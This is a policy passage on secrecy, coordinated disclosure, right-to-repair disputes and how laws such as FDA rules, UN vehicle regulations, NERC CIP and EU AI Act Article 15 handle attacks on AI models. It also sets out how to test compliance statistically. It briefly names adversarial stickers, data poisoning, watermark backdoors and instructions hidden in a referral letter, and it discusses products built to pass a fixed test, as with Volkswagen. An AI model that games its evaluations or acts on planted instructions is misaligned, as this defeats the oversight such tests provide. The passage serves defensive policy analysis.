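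Models and code are also harder to keep secret in a product that customers take home. In 2023 researchers at the Technical University of Berlin got past the protections of a Tesla Autopilot computer by briefly disturbing its power supply, and extracted code and data. The attack requires physical access, which a car's owner has.

A watermarked model that behaves oddly when its input contains a secret mark technically has a backdoor, and Adi and colleagues described the method that way when they proposed it in 2018. A hospital that tests for backdoors can't easily tell the owner's mark from an attacker's, and the owner has a reason not to reveal which is which.

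### What secrecy is worth against a substitute

Under a rule of cryptography that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key works as a secret because its owner can easily replace it, whereas a model's weights are hard to replace.

How much protection secret weights give depends mostly on how good a substitute model the attacker can build. In the medical experiments by Finlayson and colleagues, where the attackers knew which design to copy, secret weights gave the eye-disease model almost no protection from faint changes to images and gave the skin model only some. The stickers that rarely worked on commercial cars were designed to fool other models, which may have had little in common with the carmakers' own.

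These results suggest that hiding a model's design and training data may help more than hiding the weights alone. A company that adapts a freely available model loses part of that benefit, because an attacker can start from the same model. Secrecy still makes attacks harder, but the defender can't measure how much harder without trying them.

### What copyright law lets researchers do

Secrecy has legal as well as technical protection. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans people from bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted software, even in a device they own. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and U.S. Copyright Office (2024) lists those now in force.

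One exemption covers good-faith security research. It began in 2015 with a list that included land vehicles and some implanted medical devices, and later versions dropped the list. Researchers must have acquired the device lawfully, or have the owner's permission to test the system, and must work in conditions designed to avoid harm. In October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it would recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The security research exemption is among those it would renew, so it should last until October 2030 if the Librarian agrees.

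A researcher who buys a car can bypass its software locks to study its perception model. Someone who wants to test a prescription service on a company's own servers is in a weaker position. In 2024 the US Copyright Office refused a separate exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI under Section 1201, the law against bypassing digital locks. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the refusal was no judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The main obstacle for such researchers is often a company's terms of service, which let it close the account of anyone who probes the model, even if copyright law exempts the research.

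### Repairing medical devices

The disputed exemption allows people to bypass the locks on medical devices to diagnose, maintain or repair them. Independent repair companies asked for it, and the Librarian first granted it in 2021. AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, says it opposes the exemption to stop unregulated companies "hacking into life-saving medical devices". Nathan Proctor, who campaigns for repair rights at the consumer group PIRG, replies in TechNation that companies use a quirk in copyright law to deny people the right to repair what they own.

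AdvaMed and another association sued, and a federal appeals court ruled against them on 1 September 2026. LAW.co's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026) reproduces the opinion. The court accepted that repair is a fair use of the software because repairers use it to restore broken devices, copy no more than they need and don't sell a competing program.

The judges were deciding whether the Librarian had applied copyright law reasonably, not whether outside repairs are safe. The FDA examined the safety of independent servicing in 2018 and found too little evidence to say whether there was a widespread problem. It also called the continued availability of independent repairers critical to American healthcare.

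Eight weeks after the ruling, the Copyright Office reopened the matter because opponents had raised meaningful objections to renewal. Supporters of the exemption have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. The existing exemption still applies until October 2027.

Manufacturers can let technicians repair a device without letting them alter its software. If the device accepts only updates signed by its maker, a technician could read fault codes, replace a part and reinstall the genuine software, but could not install an altered version. Much of the security risk comes from designs that use one secret service password to unlock everything, because thieves can learn that password too.

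### Remote access to vehicles

Massachusetts has the same dispute over cars. A law that voters approved in 2020 requires cars that send data wirelessly to have a standardised, open platform that gives owners and the repair shops they choose direct access to mechanical data. Access to the car's diagnostic system must "not require any authorization" by the manufacturer.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, told carmakers in June 2023 not to comply. It warned that open remote access could let an attacker steer, accelerate or brake many vehicles at once. Two months later it accepted a compromise in which repair shops connect by short-range wireless, such as Bluetooth. The short range prevents an attack on a whole fleet from abroad, because an attacker would have to be near each car, but it also prevents remote repair.

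In February 2025 a federal judge rejected the carmakers' challenge to Massachusetts' auto right-to-repair law. MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025) reports that the court found their association lacked standing to sue and had not proved a conflict with federal law. The association told WBUR (2025) that the decision would create security risks. Secure Repairs called the industry's arguments about cyber risk empty in its *Statement on Ruling Upholding Massachusetts Auto Right to Repair Law*.

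The appeal judges seemed less sure at a hearing in February 2026, where one said she was "troubled" by parts of the law and the court urged both sides to look for a technical solution (Bigelow, 2026, *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*). The state's attorney general declined mediation, and the court had not ruled by late August (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026, *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision*). Maine has a similar law and has given carmakers until September 2027 to provide the platform. A U.S. House committee removed wireless access from a national repair bill in May.

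Removing all authorization would be reckless for anything that can move the car, but the manufacturer doesn't have to grant it. An independent body could issue digital credentials to repair shops, and the owner could approve each session. The car could also release fault codes freely while accepting commands only when parked. Mondaq's *Right To Repair* (2026) describes a similar move toward wider access in farm equipment, where a July 2026 settlement requires Deere to offer owners and independent repairers the tools it gives its dealers.

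### Confidential crash reports

NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance. It publishes the data monthly but withholds whatever a company claims is confidential business information, though it may review those claims later, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*.

Tesla has used this protection more than anyone else. Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, reported in May 2026 that for about a year Tesla had been the only operator to redact the narrative of every one of its automated-driving crashes. Tesla released all 17 narratives that month, and most of the crashes were not the system's fault. But in August, Electrek found that Tesla still redacted 99.9% of its crash reports. In one fatal crash, a car with driver assistance engaged was travelling at 104 mph on a road that Tesla classed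 as a street. The public version of the report omitted the narrative, the software version and whether the system was approved for that road.

Tesla argues that disclosing its crash data would let rivals learn from its mistakes without paying for them, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*. In 2026, a federal judge largely agreed, ruling in a lawsuit that The Washington Post had brought to obtain the records. The judge found that narratives and version data were confidential, but that NHTSA had not shown that releasing data on the conditions each system was designed for would cause harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

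This argument concerns competitors rather than attackers, and it is weaker than it sounds, since other robotaxi companies published their narratives and stayed in business. The missing details also have security value. Outsiders could use software versions to check whether a fault persisted after an update. They might also notice from the narratives that several cars had braked for no apparent reason at the same spot, which could be a sign that someone was using a laser or a projected image.

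A company with sole control of the evidence can also be wrong about what data it has. After a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, Tesla said it could not recover certain Autopilot data. IBTimes UK's *Tesla's Missing Autopilot Data Showed It Detected A Hazard Before Fatal Crash* reports that the victims' lawyers obtained the data with a hacker's help, and that it showed the car had detected the hazard but not made an emergency stop. A jury held Tesla 33% responsible.

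Full publication would still leave gaps, because Tesla may receive no data from a crash severe enough to destroy the car's communications equipment, according to Senator Markey's office. Putting an expiry date on confidentiality might settle part of the dispute. In December 2025 Tesla asked NHTSA to keep one set of documents confidential "in perpetuity", but an old software version still matters to the families of people killed in a crash long after it has stopped being useful to rivals.

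### Restricted maps of the grid

Secrecy is better justified for the power grid, because a detailed model of the network can help an attacker choose a target or compute false meter readings that agree with one another. The US energy regulator, FERC, restricts engineering details that could help someone plan an attack, but the general location of a power line stays public. Researchers can apply for access to the restricted details if they explain their need and sign a confidentiality agreement.

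Keeping grid models secret makes an attack harder but may not stop a determined attacker, since Xiao and Weng's simulated attacks needed no detailed model of the grid. Researchers can also publish their work without exposing a real network by building artificial grids with realistic statistics. Chu and colleagues, for example, used a 2,000-bus version of Texas that anyone can download.

Secrecy is harder to defend when it covers a utility's past failures. In 2019 a power company agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of security standards. The public notice left out its name, which journalists soon reported as Duke Energy. The next year FERC and the industry's standards body stopped publishing such notices. Naming a company with unfixed weaknesses could invite an attack, but that risk shrinks once the company fixes them. Unless violators are named, customers can't tell whether their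 utility is improving.

### Between secrecy and publication

Security researchers have long used a compromise called coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately, give the maker time to fix it, often 90 days, and then publish. Carlini and colleagues did this with their attack on language models, and the affected companies changed their services before publication. The deadline gives the maker a reason to act, but 90 days is too short for a medical scanner whose patches need clinical testing.

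The method works less well when a weakness has no fix. Researchers can then publish the result but withhold what an attacker would need to repeat it. Wang and colleagues similarly did not name the car their stickers fooled.

In a confidential audit, outside specialists examine the code or weights under a non-disclosure agreement and publish only their conclusions. This protects trade secrets, but the company often chooses and pays the auditor, and a narrow audit can give the impression that the whole system is safe. Readers need to know what the auditor tested, how long it had and what the company refused to show. Utah usefully disclosed in an update on its prescription pilot that a red team had found potential vulnerabilities, but it did not say how many there were or how severe, so outsiders could not judge the risk.

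Hospitals and utilities can negotiate contracts that place a product's source code with a third party, who releases it to them if the maker goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. For equipment that runs for 20 years, this may be more useful than a right to read the code today.

Regulators can demand more access to a model than customers can, but every extra copy of its weights is another that could be stolen. Inspectors could instead test the model on the company's own computers, using cases that the company has never seen and doesn't get to keep. The weights would stay where they are, and the company couldn't train its next model to pass the same test.

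## What laws and standards require, and how compliance can be tested

Few laws set requirements for AI models themselves, so inspectors have little to test a model against. Lawmakers wrote most security rules for hospitals, vehicles and utilities with computers, networks and software updates in mind. The EU's AI Act is the main exception, but the relevant part doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

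### Medical devices in the United States

The main binding rule is section 524B of the US law on medical devices, in force since March 2023. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA interprets "can connect" broadly, including devices that might connect unintentionally. The maker must submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and supply a software bill of materials.

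Section 524B does not mention attacks on models. A weakness to adversarial examples might count as a vulnerability that a maker must address "in a reasonable time", but it is unclear what that would mean when nobody knows how to remove the weakness completely.

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance of 3 February 2026 is much more detailed but is not binding. It advises device makers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or replay messages. A scanner maker who followed this advice would have to consider the attack in which researchers altered lung scans on their way to the radiologist. The guidance also recommends planning for attacks that harm many patients at once, for example by restarting every bedside monitor on a network.

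The FDA also advises makers to consider how ordinary software faults affect security, because an attacker who learns what triggers a rare fault can make it happen continuously. An attacker who learns what triggers a model's rare errors can do the same with them.

The FDA addresses attacks on models in a separate draft guidance on AI devices from January 2025. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the draft covers data poisoning and model theft. Blue Goat Cyber, a security consultancy, lists seven examples of AI risks that cyber threats can affect: poisoning, model inversion or stealing, evasion, leakage, overfitting, bias and drift. The last three also occur without an attacker. In October 2026, Blue Goat Cyber still described the guidance as a draft for comment.

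Even nonbinding texts can influence which devices reach the market, because the FDA's reviewers can ask about anything relevant to safety. Hogan Lovells reports a dramatic increase in questions about AI security, including data poisoning, since the draft appeared. Some concerned products with no internet connection and only a USB port. The FDA has also recognised CR515:2025, a report by the standards body AAMI on security issues specific to machine learning. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) advises companies to check that their practices meet the FDA's expectations, even though the recommendations are not binding.

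Device approval can slow repairs to a model, since some changes need a new application. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes a partial remedy, the predetermined change control plan, which lets the maker get certain changes approved in advance. A maker could perhaps use one to retrain a model against a new attack, as long as the result stayed within the plan's performance requirements.

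### Vehicles

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers vehicle cybersecurity, and Regulation 156 covers software updates. Both are binding in the EU, Japan and other countries that apply them, but not in the United States, where federal advice on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary.

Under Regulation 155, a carmaker first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the procedures it uses to find and handle risks. It then has to show that it applied those procedures to each type of vehicle, and the approval authority tests a sample of the protections. Regulation 156 requires a similar certificate for managing updates and requires the carmaker to protect updates from tampering. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026) would let an authority approve a vehicle only if that authority had also issued the certificates.

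Regulation 155 lists threats such as false messages, malicious updates and interference with sensors. A laser aimed at a lidar unit could count as interference, but a sticker on a road sign does not fit the list easily. The UK has pointed out another gap, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). Carmakers have to manage risks from their suppliers, but a robotaxi operator is a customer. An intruder in the operator's computers could send unauthorised requests to the vehicles, and the regulation does not define how to manage that risk.

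Carmakers often use ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard, to organise their cybersecurity work. It offers a way to rate an attack's feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment required. ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles published in 2024, covers unsafe behaviour caused by faults and inadequate outputs rather than by attackers.

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version, Regulation 185, will bind countries that use the UN's approval system unless they object or opt out, according to the United Nations' formal notice (2026). The US does not use that system but has joined the agreement behind the other version, a Global Technical Regulation, which American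 carmakers must follow only if US regulators write it into national law.

The Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They must also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the regulation does not prescribe a single performance metric. The manufacturer and the authority that reviews the safety case will therefore probably determine how thoroughly it deals with stickers or false laser signals.

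A manufacturer could also leave attacks such as a sticker that hides a stop sign out of its incident reports. Draft wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the car's computers, among the incidents to report. The sticker does not break into a control unit, so a manufacturer might conclude that it doesn't have to report the attack as a cyber incident.

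### Power and water companies

For the US high-voltage grid, the binding rules are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which the industry body NERC writes and the federal regulator FERC approves. The topics they cover include access, network boundaries and recovery, and some set exact deadlines. For example, utilities must assess new security patches for their more important systems at least every 35 days.

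The CIP standards do not name data poisoning or adversarial examples, and they may not cover every model an attacker might target. They concentrate on systems whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. A model that forecasts tomorrow's demand normally takes longer to affect the grid, so it may fall outside the rules, even though a false forecast could leave the operator short of power. One CIP standard protects data travelling between control centres, but it does not stop an intruder from falsifying readings inside a substation.

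American water companies have fewer binding duties. A 2018 law requires those that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to electronic systems, every five years. In 2023 the EPA tried to make states check cybersecurity during their regular inspections but withdrew the policy after several states and industry groups sued. The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology is voluntary.

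The EU's NIS2 directive covers power and water companies as well as many hospitals. National laws based on it must require measures such as access control, supply-chain security and plans for handling incidents. An organisation must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. NIS2 does not list attacks on AI models, but its definition of an incident covers any event that compromises data or services. A utility whose forecasts failed because of false weather data might therefore have to report the failure, even if nobody had entered its network.

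### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 is the most explicit binding text on attacks against models. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must also resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must take measures against:

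- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with components that someone else has already trained
- adversarial examples
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not oblige a provider to use adversarial training, because the measures can prevent an attack, detect it or respond to it. It also allows providers to achieve robustness through backup systems and fail-safe plans. A company that relied mainly on containment could argue that it complied, as long as the complete system was safe enough.

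Article 15 uses "robustness" more narrowly than many researchers do. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while adversarial examples come under cybersecurity. A provider could therefore submit a good robustness report that omits deliberate attacks. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that non-adversarial robustness often concerns a change in the kind of data a model receives, such as images from a new scanner. They also find shortcomings in the legal text and try to connect its terms with machine-learning research, so that standards bodies can develop suitable tests.

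### Which systems Article 15 covers

Article 15 applies only to AI that the Act classifies as high-risk. Medical AI generally falls into this class if EU device law already requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that critical infrastructure falls under a separate list with an earlier compliance date.

| AI system | Does Article 15 apply directly? | Start date |
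|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software that needs outside assessment | Yes, unless the Commission limits it | 2 August 2028 |
| Triage of emergency patients | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Demand forecast used only to reduce costs | Probably not, unless its failure endangers people or property | 2 December 2027 if it does |
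| Driving software in a car | No | None |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the start dates when it postponed the rules, and it also changed the definition of a safety component. AI now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A function that only optimises performance or improves efficiency is not a safety function. A model that adjusts water pressure to save electricity is hard to classify, because its purpose is efficiency but a bad setting could burst a pipe.

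Paul, Weiss, another law firm, reports that under Commission guidance on regulated products such as medical devices, AI can be high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, whatever its stated purpose. The same reasoning would make sense for a pressure controller, but a utility can't be sure that regulators will apply it.

Cars belong to a group of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply, and Article 15 is not one of them. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Paul, Weiss gives August 2028 as the date for vehicles too, which could mislead carmakers.

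Medical devices may end up in the same position. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) suggested moving them to the group that contains cars. The July 2026 changes moved machinery there, but not medical devices. The changes also require the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit Article 15 and other duties because product law already gives equal or better protection.

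### Old products and missing standards

Systems already on sale before the start dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a scan reader in July 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 15. The exemption might discourage the company from redesigning a vulnerable model, since a significant change would trigger all the Act's high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

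Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into criteria a provider can check. They are voluntary, but a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The European standards bodies are behind schedule, which the European Union gave as one reason for moving the dates. The Commission must also encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness, but Article 15 sets no deadline.

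### Does any rule set a number?

None of these laws and standards appears to set a minimum accuracy under attack, a maximum success rate for attacks or a size of input change that a model must withstand. Most of their numbers are deadlines. Road safety comes closer to having a numerical target. A footnote in the European Union's 2022 rules on automated driving gives one accidental death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of what might be acceptable, but this figure does not cover attacks.

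A single threshold for all AI would make little sense. A system that withstands faint changes to its input may still fail when someone puts stickers on an object, and an error that is harmless in one system could kill someone in another. The FDA argues that nobody can calculate the probability of a cyber incident from past data or models, so device makers should assess how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness.

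That is a good objection to requiring, for example, fewer than one successful attack a year. But a rule can still limit the percentage of attempts at a specified attack that succeed, even if nobody knows how often people will try it.

### What a testable requirement must state

Two testers can check the same requirement only if it states who the attacker is, what access they have, how much effort they can make, what counts as a successful attack, and how much success is unacceptable. The values in this table are examples, not recommended limits.

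| | Prescription service | Car that responds to stop signs | Grid control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A patient with a verified account | A vandal who owns the same model of car | An intruder who knows the grid's layout |
| Access | Can type anything and read the replies | Can put stickers on up to 5% of a sign | Can change every reading from one substation |
| Effort | 20 requests in 30 days | 40 hours of preparation | One week of preparation |
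| Success | A drug outside the patient's valid prescriptions reaches the pharmacy | The car crosses the stop line without stopping | The estimated flow on a line is wrong by over 10% with no alarm |
| Limit | Below 1% of attackers | Below 1% of approaches | Below 1% of attempts |

Tests should define success in terms of harm or something close to it. If the prescription model recommends a forbidden drug but separate software blocks the order, the service has passed. Testing the model alone is still useful for finding weaknesses, but a safe service might fail such a test, or a service whose other software is easy to deceive might pass it.

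The FDA recommends that device makers report on penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a product. The report should cover the testers' expertise and independence, the test's scope and duration, the methods and the findings. The FDA's advice doesn't set a limit that reviewers could use to decide when a result is bad enough to keep the device off the market. For carmakers, ISO/SAE 21434's ratings for time, expertise and equipment could help describe the attacker's effort.

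The AI Act could support similar reporting, because Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested it. A statement with all five parts would let a hospital compare two products or repeat the test, which it could not do from a phrase like "tested against adversarial attacks".

### What 300 failed attacks prove

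Suppose testers attack a system n times and never succeed. The true success rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate p that is reasonably consistent with this result, they can solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If 300 independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident that the attack success rate is below about 1%, because at a 1% rate all 300 would fail in only about 5% of such tests. A single success would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

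The attempts must also be independent. If testers drive past a sign ten times at each of 30 places, they get 300 results, but the ten runs at one place may all turn out the same way. In the worst case they have only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is 9.5%.

More importantly, the 1% figure applies only to the attacks the testers tried. In the sticker test on four commercial cars, a tester who tried only the least successful of the three attacks could have missed the vulnerable car, even after many drives past the signs.

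Skilled attackers adapt, so a realistic trial is a whole campaign rather than one input. It may be practical to repeat automated attacks 300 times, but 300 human campaigns of 40 hours each would take one person more than six years (12,000 hours). If ten independent teams all failed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate would still be about 26%. A regulator could use large automated tests to measure known attacks and a few expert teams to look for new ones, without treating the experts' failure as proof of a low success rate.

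### Process duties or performance tests

Regulators often prefer process duties because attackers can change their methods faster than lawmakers can change a test. A list of attacks from 2018 might have included stickers on road signs but not instructions hidden in a referral letter. A duty to keep looking for new threats covers both, and it also covers the years after a sale, when the FDA expects weaknesses to become easier to exploit.

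Companies can also design a product to pass a fixed test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million diesel cars contained software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution during it. Even if an AI developer didn't intend to cheat, training a model on the published test stickers could improve its score without making it much safer against other stickers.

A company can meet process duties by completing all the paperwork and still sell a weak product. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* proposes yes-or-no compliance checks, including whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. On that check alone, a provider whose model failed every test could truthfully answer yes. In a similar case from conventional security, the retailer Target received a payment-card security certificate in September 2013, and thieves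 stole about 40 million card numbers from it later that year.

The Volkswagen case also shows the value of performance tests that a company can't predict. Researchers noticed the discrepancy when they measured emissions on ordinary roads instead of in a laboratory. Inspectors of driving AI could choose new signs, places and attacks for each test, and publish the kinds of attack but not the exact examples.

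Some rules, such as the EU's 2022 rules on automated driving, already combine performance tests with the manufacturer's documentation because the systems are so complex. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the new UN rules as a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology. The UN forum could strengthen them by having independent testers attack each type of vehicle, using a list of threats that manufacturers must keep up to date.

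Testing would also have to continue after approval, because retraining can remove one weakness and introduce another. A regulator could require a short set of automated attacks before each update and a full test once a year or after a major change, since repeating every test after every small update would delay urgent repairs. If a product failed, the regulator could restrict its use until the maker fixed it. For example, it could require a doctor to approve every prescription or bar a car's automated mode from roads with stop signs.
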